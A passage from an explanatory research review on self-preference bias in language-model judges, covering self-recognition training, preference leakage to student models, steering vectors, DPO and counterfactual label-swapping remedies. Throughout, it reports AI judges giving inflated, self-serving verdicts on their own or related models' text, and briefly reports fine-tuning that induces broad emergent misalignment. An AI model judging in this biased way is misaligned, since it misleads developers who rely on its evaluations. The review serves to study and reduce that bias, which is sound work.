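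That explanation seems incomplete, because the model's confidence on the two questions only partly matched pair by pair. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.41 to 0.74 on XSUM after training on XSUM, but was only 0.42 on CNN after training on CNN.

Llama 2 fits neither explanation well. Training on CNN raised its self-recognition score on that dataset from 0.51 to 0.59 but left its self-preference score at 0.50. Before training, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 83% of its authorship verdicts on XSUM and all of them on CNN, so its scores are weak evidence of whether it could recognize its own summaries.

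### Teaching a judge to claim another model's text

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and also tested what the training teaches. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 30B with LoRA adapters. Each dataset had only 100 samples, 80 for training and 20 for validation. Half of the texts came from the model being fine-tuned and half from other models.

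Each model went through seven separate training runs. Four used ShareGPT, a collection of general chat requests, and differed in whether the texts came in pairs or one at a time, and whether they appeared inside the user's message or as the model's own earlier turns. The other three runs used pairs of article summaries, code or answers to safety-related questions, all inside the user's message.

The fine-tuned models then judged answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, each ranking its original model's answers among those of the other models. After training on ShareGPT pairs inside the user's message, the format closest to the judging task, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own text 0.76 places higher on average and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts inside the user's message produced smaller increases of 0.14 and 0.37 places, respectively. The other runs had weaker and less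 consistent effects. Llama ranked its own text lower after five of its seven runs. St. Amand and colleagues suggest this may be noise or a small model's difficulty in applying what it learned from two-way choices to a ranking.

The rise in the other two models has at least two possible explanations. The judges might have come to favor text they took to be their own, or training might only have made them better at telling styles apart. To test this, St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, and Qwen to claim text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B. A judge that had only become more sensitive to style would have no reason to favor the text it had learned to claim. But both judges came to favor that text, even though another model had written it. GPT-OSS 20B moved Qwen's text up by 1.14 places, and Qwen moved GPT-OSS 120B's text up by 0.33.

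This is good evidence against the style-discrimination account, but it doesn't show that the judge needs any idea of authorship. Training rewarded GPT-OSS 20B for choosing text that reads like Qwen's, and that habit could carry over to ranking, as the habit of choosing longer summaries did in GPT-3.5. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the same judge on the same pairs but asking "Which text did Model A write?", with no mention of the judge itself. The judge's preference for Qwen's text would rise just as much if the cause were a habit, but not if it were perceived authorship.

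Experiments that change authorship labels instead of model weights also suggest that perceived authorship affects self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues told judge models who had written each summary, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with true labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly chose the summary labeled as its own. On CNN, its preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference barely changed on either dataset. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a related effect, in which models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they identified as at the time.

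### How far the training carried over

St. Amand and colleagues also tested each model on formats and kinds of text excluded from its training. The table gives the average change in percentage points. For the two preference tests, this is the change in how much a model favored its own text, and for all the others, how accurately it identified that text.

| Test left out of training | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
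|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on general chat, in other formats* | | | |
| Pairs in the user's message | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| Single texts in the user's message | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Pairs as the model's earlier turns | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| Single texts as the model's earlier turns | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Preference between two texts | +31 | +5 | +47 |
| Preference, one text at a time | +17 | +12 | +5 |
| *Trained on pairs, with other kinds of text* | | | |
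| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |
| Safety questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| General chat | +15 | +30 | +18 |

Qwen's gains in recognition carried over well between formats, but it got worse on summaries and safety questions when it had trained on other kinds of text. GPT-OSS 20B's gains barely carried over between formats, but they carried over moderately to three of the four kinds of text.

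Broader recognition did not go with a larger bias either. GPT-OSS 20B had the largest shift on AlpacaEval despite its poor transfer between formats, while Llama gained 31 points in choosing its own text from a pair but then mostly ranked that text lower on AlpacaEval. A developer could therefore conclude that training had made Llama much more biased or less biased, depending on whether they tested it only with pairs or only with rankings. St. Amand and colleagues did not check whether the new rankings were less accurate than the old ones.

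In models that have had no such training, preferring a text may also lead a model to identify it as its own. Across 18 model configurations, St. Amand and colleagues found that how accurately a model picked out its own text from a pair closely tracked how often it called that text better, with preference accounting for 61% to 89% of the variance, depending on the kind of text. They conclude that models often claim whichever text they consider better. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points a model was rated above its rival on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, and fell below chance against much stronger rivals. But quality explains only part of this, since 21 of 23 configurations still scored above chance against a rival of equal rating, at about 60% on average.

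If a judge claims a text because it likes it, then making the judge worse at claiming texts will not change what it likes.

### When ordinary training produces recognition

Developers do not normally train models to identify their own writing, but models may still acquire this ability during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* reports that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could reliably tell its own text from human text, while the base version, which had only been through pretraining, could not. The chat version probably relied on experience with its own outputs during post-training.

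G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, traced the change through the stages of post-training. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next token while it reads a text. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, this uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Chat models' next-token predictions had lower entropy when the models read their own answers than when they read other models' answers to the same questions. Entropy is 0 when a model gives one token all the probability and about 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. Unlike perplexity, it does not depend on which token actually comes next. The entropy gap between a model's own answers and others' was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion.

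OLMo-3 32B is useful here because its developers released a copy from each stage of training. G. and Lindsey presented the texts as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, or without any chat formatting.

| Stage | Is entropy lower on the model's own text? |
|---|---|
| Base model | No |
| After SFT | Only in the assistant's turn |
| After DPO | In all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | In all three, by a wider margin |

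A judge usually reads the competing answers inside the user's message, so in OLMo-3 the signal would have become available to a judge only with DPO. This is an inference from a single model. G. and Lindsey measured entropy rather than verdicts, so they do not show that the model's self-preference rose at the same stage.

They also found that a model's reports about its own text do not depend on this signal. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer a question and then report whether someone had supplied the opening words of its answer. The report depends partly on what the model stores while reading the question, and replacing this with what it stores for a related question could reverse the report. When the researchers applied only the part of the change that tracks entropy and surprise, the report stayed the same. When they applied only the rest, it flipped. So training a model to fail at the question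 "did you write this?" might not affect the implicit signal. If familiarity drives self-preference, that signal matters more than the model's reports.

Data from Chen and colleagues complicate the idea that self-preference bias develops alongside self-recognition in post-training. Base models already had positive DBG scores, meaning they picked their own answers more often than the gold judges did. In one comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points and its chat version 0.2. If base models cannot recognize their own text, recognition did not cause their positive scores. But a base model is a poor judge, and the control that Roytburg and colleagues designed might well remove much of its score.

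Chen and colleagues also tested whether shared training data reduces the bias. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 UltraChat conversations, expecting the two models to write and judge more alike. The DBG scores fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The paper attributes the starting scores to the chat versions, but they appear to belong to the base models. The chat versions released by Meta and Alibaba, trained on different data with different methods, scored 6.1 and 7.6.

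With 500 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so Qwen's fall could be due to chance. Llama's fall is too large for that, but it may have happened because fine-tuning made Llama a better judge. Comparing these results with those from a pair of models fine-tuned on different datasets of equal quality would show whether training on the same data matters.

### Favoritism toward models trained on the judge's text

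Training can also create favoritism without changing the judge, as when a judge favors student models trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another.

Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score for two models is

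$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen-2.5-14B students. Because the score compares two judges with each other, any preference they share cancels out. The result for GPT-4o and Llama may therefore reflect similar preferences rather than fairness.

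These students had all learned to imitate a judge's answers through SFT, and other methods gave much lower scores. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 5.2% when students first learned from human-written answers and the judge only chose between pairs of answers for DPO. It was −2.7% when the student saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt but wasn't trained on them. The score also rose with the share of model-written text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it vanished. When a student's own answers were used to train a new student, the score was still about 20%.

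The judges favored their students without being able to identify them. When asked which of two texts came from their student, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. The texts were still distinguishable, since BERT, a much smaller language model trained as a classifier, identified which of three students wrote a text 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so judges evidently respond to a familiar style even without recognizing its source.

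### Does weakening recognition reduce the bias?

If strengthening recognition raises self-preference, weakening it might lower self-preference. No published experiment appears to have tested this by training a judge to recognize its own text less well and then measuring its bias. The correlation between recognition and self-preference is well documented. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 in cases where a judge wrongly prefers its own answer, but that study lowers recognition by altering the texts, not by training the judge.

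The control runs by Panickssery and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary lowered its recognition score on CNN to 0.17 and its preference score to 0.19. A model that couldn't tell the summaries apart would have a recognition score of 0.5, so the 0.17 shows that GPT-3.5 had learned to reject its own summaries consistently, which replaces one bias with another. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 to answer at random or always with "1", and both scores were then 0.5. All of these models' verdicts flipped when the summaries changed places, so they showed no self-preference only because they had stopped judging the summaries.

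The experiments that raised self-recognition show that recognition, or at least training on it, can produce self-preference. They do not show that recognition produces most of the bias in ordinary judges. GPT-3.5 had a recognition score of only 0.54 on XSUM before training, so there was little recognition to remove, and preference leakage occurs even when explicit recognition is near or below chance. The redirection test also suggests that removing recognition could backfire, because a judge that learns to claim another model's text instead of its own may start to favor that model.

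Weakening self-recognition could have harmful effects outside judging. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. In most cases this fine-tuning also reduced self-recognition to about chance. Training on 2,000 pairs of summaries with random answers to "which one is yours?" made the misalignment worse. Training on the correct answers, before or after the harmful examples, generally reduced it. Training on ordinary factual questions or correct advice after the harmful examples worked about as well or better, so part of the benefit is not specific to recognition.

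Tagade and colleagues measured misalignment but did not test for self-preference. Using their random-label models as judges would be an easy first test of whether weaker self-recognition reduces self-preference. If it did, developers would face a trade-off, because the kind of training that protected these models against misalignment also made GPT-3.5, GPT-OSS and Qwen favor their own text.

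## Experiments that fine-tune judges against self-preference

Developers can try to make a judge fairer by training its verdicts directly rather than targeting its self-recognition. Few researchers have published such experiments, and their results depend heavily on what they used as a proxy for ground truth.

### DPO and steering vectors on the same judge

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO against a prompt and two kinds of steering vector. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSUM news articles, and Llama then picked the better summary in each pair. The majority vote of three gold judges, Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counted as correct. All the judges saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs that showed position bias.

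They sorted the rest into three groups. In the biased cases, Llama picked its own summary and the gold judges picked GPT-3.5's. In one such pair, about an inquiry into Edinburgh's trams, Llama's summary included a date, 2003, that was not in the article. In the second group, both Llama and the gold judges picked Llama's summary, and in the third, both picked GPT-3.5's. No group covered pairs where Llama picked GPT-3.5's summary and the gold judges picked Llama's. The experiment therefore can't show how the treatments affect a judge that undervalues its own work, although Yang and colleagues found many judges of that kind.

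Barzdukas and colleagues used DPO to train a LoRA adapter toward the gold verdicts, making three passes over all three groups. The prompts did not reveal who wrote each summary. Llama's own summary was the correct choice in some examples, so the judge could not reach a low loss by always voting for GPT-3.5.

The prompt treatment was a reminder to Llama that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, with an instruction to watch for this but still choose its own summary if it was objectively better.

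Steering vectors leave the weights alone. At each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token it has read. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers multiply by a chosen strength and add to the activations while the model is working. Barzdukas and colleagues built theirs in two ways. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), they recorded the activations $h_L$ at layer $L$ for a set $X_+$ of examples with unbiased verdicts and a set $X_-$ with biased ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

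$$v_{\text{CAA}} = \frac{1}{|X_+|}\sum_{X_+} h_L - \frac{1}{|X_-|}\sum_{X_-} h_L.$$

The second method finds a vector $h$ by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen. The program adjusts $h$ to minimize

$$-\log P(y_+ \mid x; h) - \log\big(1 - P(y_- \mid x; h)\big),$$

where $x$ is the judging prompt, $y_+$ is a vote for GPT-3.5's summary and $y_-$ is Llama's original vote for its own. This took only 20 steps, on the fifth of the biased cases in which Llama had been most confident. The researchers made a labeled version of each vector, from prompts that marked the summaries as Llama's or another model's, and an unlabeled version.

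The table gives the share of verdicts that each treatment reversed. An ideal treatment would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the other two.

| Treatment | Biased verdicts | Sound votes for GPT-3.5 | Sound votes for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| DPO | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Optimized vector, labeled | 23% | 83% | 78% |
| CAA vector, labeled | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Optimized vector, unlabeled | 97% | 50% | 47% |
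| CAA vector, unlabeled | 97% | 23% | 87% |

The prompt row is hard to believe as printed, because it implies that the reminder left every unjustified vote for Llama's summary in place and overturned every justified one. The row makes sense if its last two figures are the shares of votes that stayed the same, which is how the researchers define stability in their text. The reminder would then have had almost no effect, changing 12% of the justified votes for GPT-3.5 and no others. The DPO row is plausible as printed, since training rewarded the justified votes.

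Three of the four steering vectors reversed 97% of the biased verdicts, but they also damaged many sound ones. With the unlabeled CAA vector, Llama voted for GPT-3.5's summary in 97% of the biased cases, in 77% of the cases where that summary deserved to win, and in 87% of the cases where it deserved to lose. It was thus close to voting for GPT-3.5 regardless of the summaries' quality. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may correspond to several directions in the activations, or to something no single direction can capture. The optimized vectors also had a simpler problem, which was that their loss did not penalize damage to sound verdicts.

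The unlabeled optimized vector also moved Llama's average probability of choosing itself close to the gold judges' average, but it reversed about half of the sound verdicts on each side. A judge can therefore have the right self-win rate and still get many individual cases wrong.

DPO was the only treatment that changed biased verdicts much more readily than sound ones. This result may be too favorable, because Barzdukas and colleagues say they trained on all the examples in the three groups and describe no held-out test set. DPO was therefore probably scored on examples it had trained on, and the steering vectors may have been too. But 49% is a low score for examples the model had already seen, which suggests that the training was too weak. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate used for Genii, the method described below. A longer or stronger run might have reversed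 more of the biased verdicts, but only a test on new articles could show whether the judge had learned anything general.

The comparison covers one judge and one task. Llama also overrated its own answers on a set of programming problems, but the researchers report no treatment results for those problems.

### When the gold labels are wrong

Barzdukas and colleagues checked 283 of the gold verdicts by hand. People agreed with 80.2% of them overall. They agreed with 90.5% of the verdicts where Llama and the gold judges had both picked GPT-3.5's summary and 84.7% where both had picked Llama's, but only 43.8% in the biased cases, which the treatments were meant to correct.

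Gold errors are concentrated in the cases where the judge and the gold verdict disagree. Suppose the gold judges are wrong 10% of the time and the judge in training 20% of the time, independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The judge alone is wrong in $0.2 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of cases, and the gold judges alone are wrong in $0.1 \times 0.8 = 8\%$. The gold verdict is therefore wrong in 8 of every 26 disagreements, or 31%, about three times its overall error rate. Training changes the judge's verdicts mainly in these disagreements, so it depends most on the least reliable gold labels.

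The four agreement rates also imply that biased cases made up between 11% and 22% of the verdicts checked, since the overall figure was 80.2%. If the test cases had the same mix, DPO changed the total share of verdicts matching the gold judges by between −4 and +5 percentage points. Sound verdicts were so much more common that changing about a tenth of them could cancel the benefit of correcting half of the biased ones. The unlabeled optimized vector, despite its 97%, would have lowered the total by 18 to 31 points.

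When the human checkers had to choose one of the two summaries, they agreed with Llama in 56.2% of the "biased" cases. A judge that copied every gold verdict would therefore have agreed with people slightly less often than the untrained Llama did. The percentage comes from only about 30 to 60 cases, so it is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. But labels that match human choices no more often than chance can't show that a judge has become fairer, whether a treatment reverses 49% of its verdicts or 97%.

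DPO can also turn a small imbalance in the labels into a strong preference. Take a set of comparisons that the judge can't tell apart, and let $q$ be the share of labels that favor the other model's text. Let $\Delta$ be the increase, since training began, in the judge's log-odds of voting for that text. The average loss over the set is

$$-q\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

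which is lowest when

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Barzdukas and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If 60% of the labels favor the other text, the loss is lowest when $\Delta$ is about 4.05, which would take a judge from even odds to a 98% probability of voting for that text. SFT on the same labels would bring the probability to 60%. Few training runs get that close to the minimum, but training moves the judge toward it, so a developer who doubts the labels has reason to use a larger $\beta$ or stop early.

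Even with accurate labels, a judge's wrong vote for its own text may come from poor judgment rather than self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, who include most of the *Breaking the Mirror* team, later applied their substitution control to Llama 3.1 8B on other tasks. On AlpacaEval, the judge gave its own losing answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' losing answers. On MMLU, the difference was 0.3 points. They warn that existing treatments may be acting on noise. DPO may have made Llama a better judge of summaries without reducing its self-preference.

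Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, avoid this confusion by starting from pairs that the judge already gets right. They add an irrelevant feature, such as a citation or a confident tone, and check whether the verdict changes. If it does, the judge's inability to tell the two answers apart is an unlikely explanation. They also train judges on similar material, using reinforcement learning for those that write out their verdicts, and report that this reduces bias while largely preserving accuracy. Their benchmark covers 12 biases, including length, flattery and position, but not self-preference.

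### Genii and the typical answer

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, let a group of models generate its own training signal instead of using labels from outside judges. They apply their method, Genii, to a group of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

1. Take one of 7,992 instructions and questions, and have one model write five answers to it.
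2. Have the other two models answer the same question.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar each of the five is to the other models' answers.
4. Repeat with each model in the leading role, which gives 15 scored answers.
5. Take the answer with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, and train all three models on this pair with DPO.

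If $y$ is an answer by model $i$, $y_j$ is the answer by model $j$, and the group has $m$ models, the score of $y$ is its average cosine similarity to the others' answers:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos\big(\text{Emb}(y), \text{Emb}(y_j)\big).$$

Suppose three models are asked where the family in the television series *This Is Us* lives. If two answer Pittsburgh and the third answers Delaware, the Delaware answer gets a low score and will probably become the rejected one. The majority is right here, but if two models had shared a mistake, the same scoring would have trained all three against the correct answer. Genii therefore relies on the typical answer being the better one. To check this, Liu, Xu and colleagues had people choose the best of six answers to each of 200 instructions. The highest-scoring answer matched the human choice more than 60% of the time, compared with about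 17% expected by chance.

The training pairs contain answers to questions, not verdicts, so any improvement in judging has to come about indirectly. To measure it, the researchers used harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP). They collected questions from three trivia and fact-finding datasets (NQ, HotpotQA and TriviaQA) on which exactly one of two models had answered correctly. A judge's HSPP is

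$$\text{HSPP} = \frac{\text{cases where its own answer is wrong and it picks that answer}}{\text{all cases where its own answer is wrong}}.$$

This metric is almost the same as the $U$ that Roytburg and colleagues start from, but it lacks their control for poor judgment. A judge that guessed would score 50%, and one that always declared a tie would score zero because ties do not count as picking its own answer.

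The table compares Genii with the untrained models and with a supervised baseline called Judgment SFT, which trains each judge on verdicts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Accuracy is the average over five standard judging tests. The last six rows come from a second experiment with a group of three Qwen2.5 models.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy | HSPP, NQ | HSPP, HotpotQA | HSPP, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
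| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 49.7 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| | Judgment SFT | 60.9 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| | Genii | 49.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 60.5 | 32.4 | 40.6 | 46.4 |
| | Judgment SFT | 62.6 | 30.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| | Genii | 64.2 | 28.9 | 34.4 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 63.6 | 63.5 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| | Judgment SFT | 61.8 | 58.7 | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| | Genii | 66.7 | 52.1 | 50.4 | 49.2 |
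| *Qwen group:* 3B | None | 53.3 | 35.1 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| | Genii | 53.2 | 17.3 | 21.1 | 17.4 |
| 7B | None | 63.6 | 63.5 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| | Genii | 64.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| 14B | None | 68.9 | 48.2 | 45.5 | 21.4 |
| | Genii | 70.8 | 38.1 | 39.0 | 31.1 |

Genii lowered HSPP in 17 of the 18 comparisons with an untrained model. The exception is Qwen2.5 14B on TriviaQA, where HSPP rose from 21.4% to 31.1%. This was the strongest model in its group, and the two smaller ones may have outvoted it on facts it knew, though the researchers do not test that explanation. Llama gained little. Its HSPP was already very low, and its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 66.2% on PreferenceBench and from 47.2% to 46.0% on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback scores are below 50% on a two-way choice, which suggests that Llama often declared a tie or gave no usable verdict. That would also keep its HSPP low.

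In the mixed group, Qwen2.5 7B's HSPP fell only to about 50%, the level of a judge that guesses, although its results look the most impressive. In the Qwen group, its HSPP on NQ fell from 63.5% to 29.6%. HSPP depends on which models supply the competing answers, and these differ between the two groups, yet Liu, Xu and colleagues report identical scores for the untrained 7B model in both, to two decimal places. If they reused the mixed group's baseline, some of the fall in the Qwen group comes from the change in opponents.

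A larger problem is that the answers in the HSPP test came from the untrained models, so after training with Genii, each judge was assessing text by an earlier version of itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the trained models assigned higher perplexity to those old wrong answers, which they take as a sign of weaker bias. It could equally mean that the old answers no longer resembled the judge's own writing. If familiarity drives self-preference, the trained judge may now prefer its new style instead, and only a test on its new answers could rule that out.

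One of their control runs supports this worry. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on randomly chosen pairs, ignoring what the group considered typical. Its HSPP still fell from 63.5% to 53.8% on NQ and from 62.9% to 50.9% on HotpotQA, nearly as far as with Genii, so most of this model's improvement on these two datasets did not require the group's opinion. For Gemma, however, random pairs raised HSPP on NQ from 32.4% to 40.3%, and SFT on the typical answers alone raised it to 51.3%, so both the scoring and the use of DPO seem to have mattered there.

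Training every model on the same pairs may also make their answers more alike, leaving each model with less of a distinct style to prefer. Chen and colleagues had found that bias fell in two models trained on the same conversations. Either way, agreement within the group can't correct a preference that all the models share.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trains toward agreement but leaves the judges unchanged. Ten judges compare models' answers, and each judge's verdicts produce a set of Elo ratings, like those used to rank chess players. A small neural network takes embeddings of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, and sets how far each verdict moves the ratings. Training pulls each judge's ratings toward the average of all the judges. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges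 did; afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher.

The training was designed to produce most of that narrowing, so the narrowing is weak evidence of fairness. The rise in average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can make an unusually accurate judge slightly worse and may reinforce a bias shared by most of the judges.

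### Learning from another model's verdicts

Judgment SFT relies on the larger model's judgments being correct. It raised Llama's accuracy by 11 points, while Genii lowered it slightly. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe Genii as outperforming supervised training, which is true of average accuracy for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Judgment SFT also lowered HSPP in eight of nine comparisons, though usually by less than Genii did. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy as a judge fell from 63.6% to 61.8% while its HSPP on TriviaQA fell by 18 points, so measured self-preference can fall without judging getting better.

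A teacher model can also pass on its favoritism to the judge it trains. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts and written reasons. They then tested it on pairs of answers, one deliberately flawed and written by GPT-4, the other sound and written by another model. Mistral picked the sound answer 32.2% of the time before training and 18.2% after, compared with 26.9% after the same training with GPT-3.5 as teacher. Training on GPT-4's verdicts also raised Mistral's agreement with people on MT-Bench, a standard test, from 57.1% to 70.0%, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the bias.

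Part of the bias comes from the written reasons. Even when the researchers kept only comparisons where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict, the judge trained on GPT-4's reasons did worse, at 18.0% against 23.0%. In its reasons, GPT-4 often praised depth and citations, which are typical of its own answers.

Their remedy, AGDe-Judge, uses a second model as an assistant. They first train a helper model with DPO on answer pairs that GPT-4 and the assistant rank the same way. They use the helper to compute a margin for each comparison in the training data, $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ in the notation of the DPO loss, and discard comparisons with a margin below 5. The assistant then lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's reasons to account for those flaws. Finally, they train the judge on the remaining data with SFT.

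With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the judge picked the sound answer 39.1% of the time, compared with 27.4% for filtering alone and 33.5% for rewriting alone. The result is sensitive to the cutoff, since a margin of 0 gave 27.7% and a margin of 10 gave 23.9%. Training on verdicts and reasons by Qwen2.5 7B, without GPT-4, was simpler and did nearly as well, at 36.0%. Even the best version failed to pick the sound answer in about six cases out of ten. Some of that failure must come from how persuasive the flawed answers are, because untrained Mistral, which had no GPT-4 verdicts to learn from in this experiment, also did badly.

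*FairJudge* (2026) also uses a stronger teacher. Its DPO stage treats the teacher's verdict as the preferred answer and the verdict of the current judge or a weaker one as the rejected answer. The examples vary features that should not matter, including answer order, length and which teacher model the material came from. The trained 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human verdicts on 76.8% of one test set, up from 69.6% before training. Without the DPO stage, it reached 75.7%. The researchers measured accuracy and consistency but not self-preference, so it is unknown whether varying a text's origin in training reduces a judge's preference for its own text.

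## Training on counterfactual examples and swapped authorship labels

Training on gold verdicts works only as well as the verdicts, which are least reliable when the judge disagrees with them. But a developer can know that a verdict should not change without knowing which verdict is right. If only the information about who wrote the texts changes, the judge should still pick the same text. Counterfactual data augmentation uses this principle to create training examples. The developer copies a comparison, changes an irrelevant feature in the copy, and keeps the correct verdict. When that feature is the identity label, the original and the copy form a swapped-authorship pair.

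No published study appears to have trained a judge directly on swapped-authorship pairs, so the method is still a proposal. The evidence for it comes from measurements of how labels affect judges and from training experiments with other irrelevant cues.

### Origins in fairness research

The idea comes from research on discrimination by classifiers. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, built on a 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness and on earlier work that swapped gendered words in training data. They studied a classifier for toxic comments, which gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They call a classifier $f$ counterfactually fair if, for every text $x$ and every copy $x'$ in which only the identity term differs,

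$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

Garg and colleagues compared three remedies. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Counterfactual augmentation adds altered copies of the examples to the training set with their original labels. Logit pairing penalizes the model when its outputs for an example and its altered copy differ. They report that blindness and logit pairing, but not augmentation, solved the problem, and that there was no loss of accuracy.

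Blindness for a judge means deleting the identity labels, the obvious choice where possible. This is harder when a model revises its own draft, because the conversation shows who wrote the text. Garg and colleagues also warn that a blinded model may discriminate using other signals that correlate with the identity term; for a judge, the main such signal is the prose.

Some swaps should change the model's answer. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so Garg and colleagues exclude such pairs from the fairness requirement. Similarly, if a judge has to decide whether a hotel review describes a real stay, a label attributing the review to a language model is relevant evidence. A developer should leave such tasks out of the training set, or the judge will learn to ignore relevant information.

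### Four versions of one comparison

Let $c$ be a comparison between texts A and B, $o$ the order in which they appear, and $\ell$ an assignment of identity labels, with $\ell'$ the same labels exchanged. The invariance condition is

$$P(\text{A wins} \mid c, \ell, o) = P(\text{A wins} \mid c, \ell', o)$$

for every comparison and both orders. Since position bias could interfere, the judge should also give A the same probability when the order changes.

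Suppose an article reports that a bridge will close on Monday. Summary A, written by another model, gives the correct day. Summary B, written by the judge model, gives Tuesday but is otherwise just as good. The pair yields four training examples, because the authorship labels can be correct or swapped and the summaries can appear in either order.

| Version | Shown first | Shown second | Labels | Chosen verdict | Rejected verdict |
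|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, "another model" | B, "you" | True | "1" | "2" |
| 2 | A, "you" | B, "another model" | False | "1" | "2" |
| 3 | B, "you" | A, "another model" | True | "2" | "1" |
| 4 | B, "another model" | A, "you" | False | "2" | "1" |

A judge that always picks the text labeled "you" is right only in versions 2 and 4, and one that always picks the first text is right only in versions 1 and 2. No rule based on labels and positions alone can get more than two of the four right, so the judge has to read the summaries to do better.

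### What the losses enforce

Good training data may not be enough, because the loss determines what the judge learns from it. Suppose that before training, the content of the summaries contributes 0.5 to the judge's log-odds of voting for A. The labels add 1 if A is labeled "you" and subtract 1 if B is. The judge then votes for A with probability 0.82 in versions 2 and 4 and 0.38 in versions 1 and 3.

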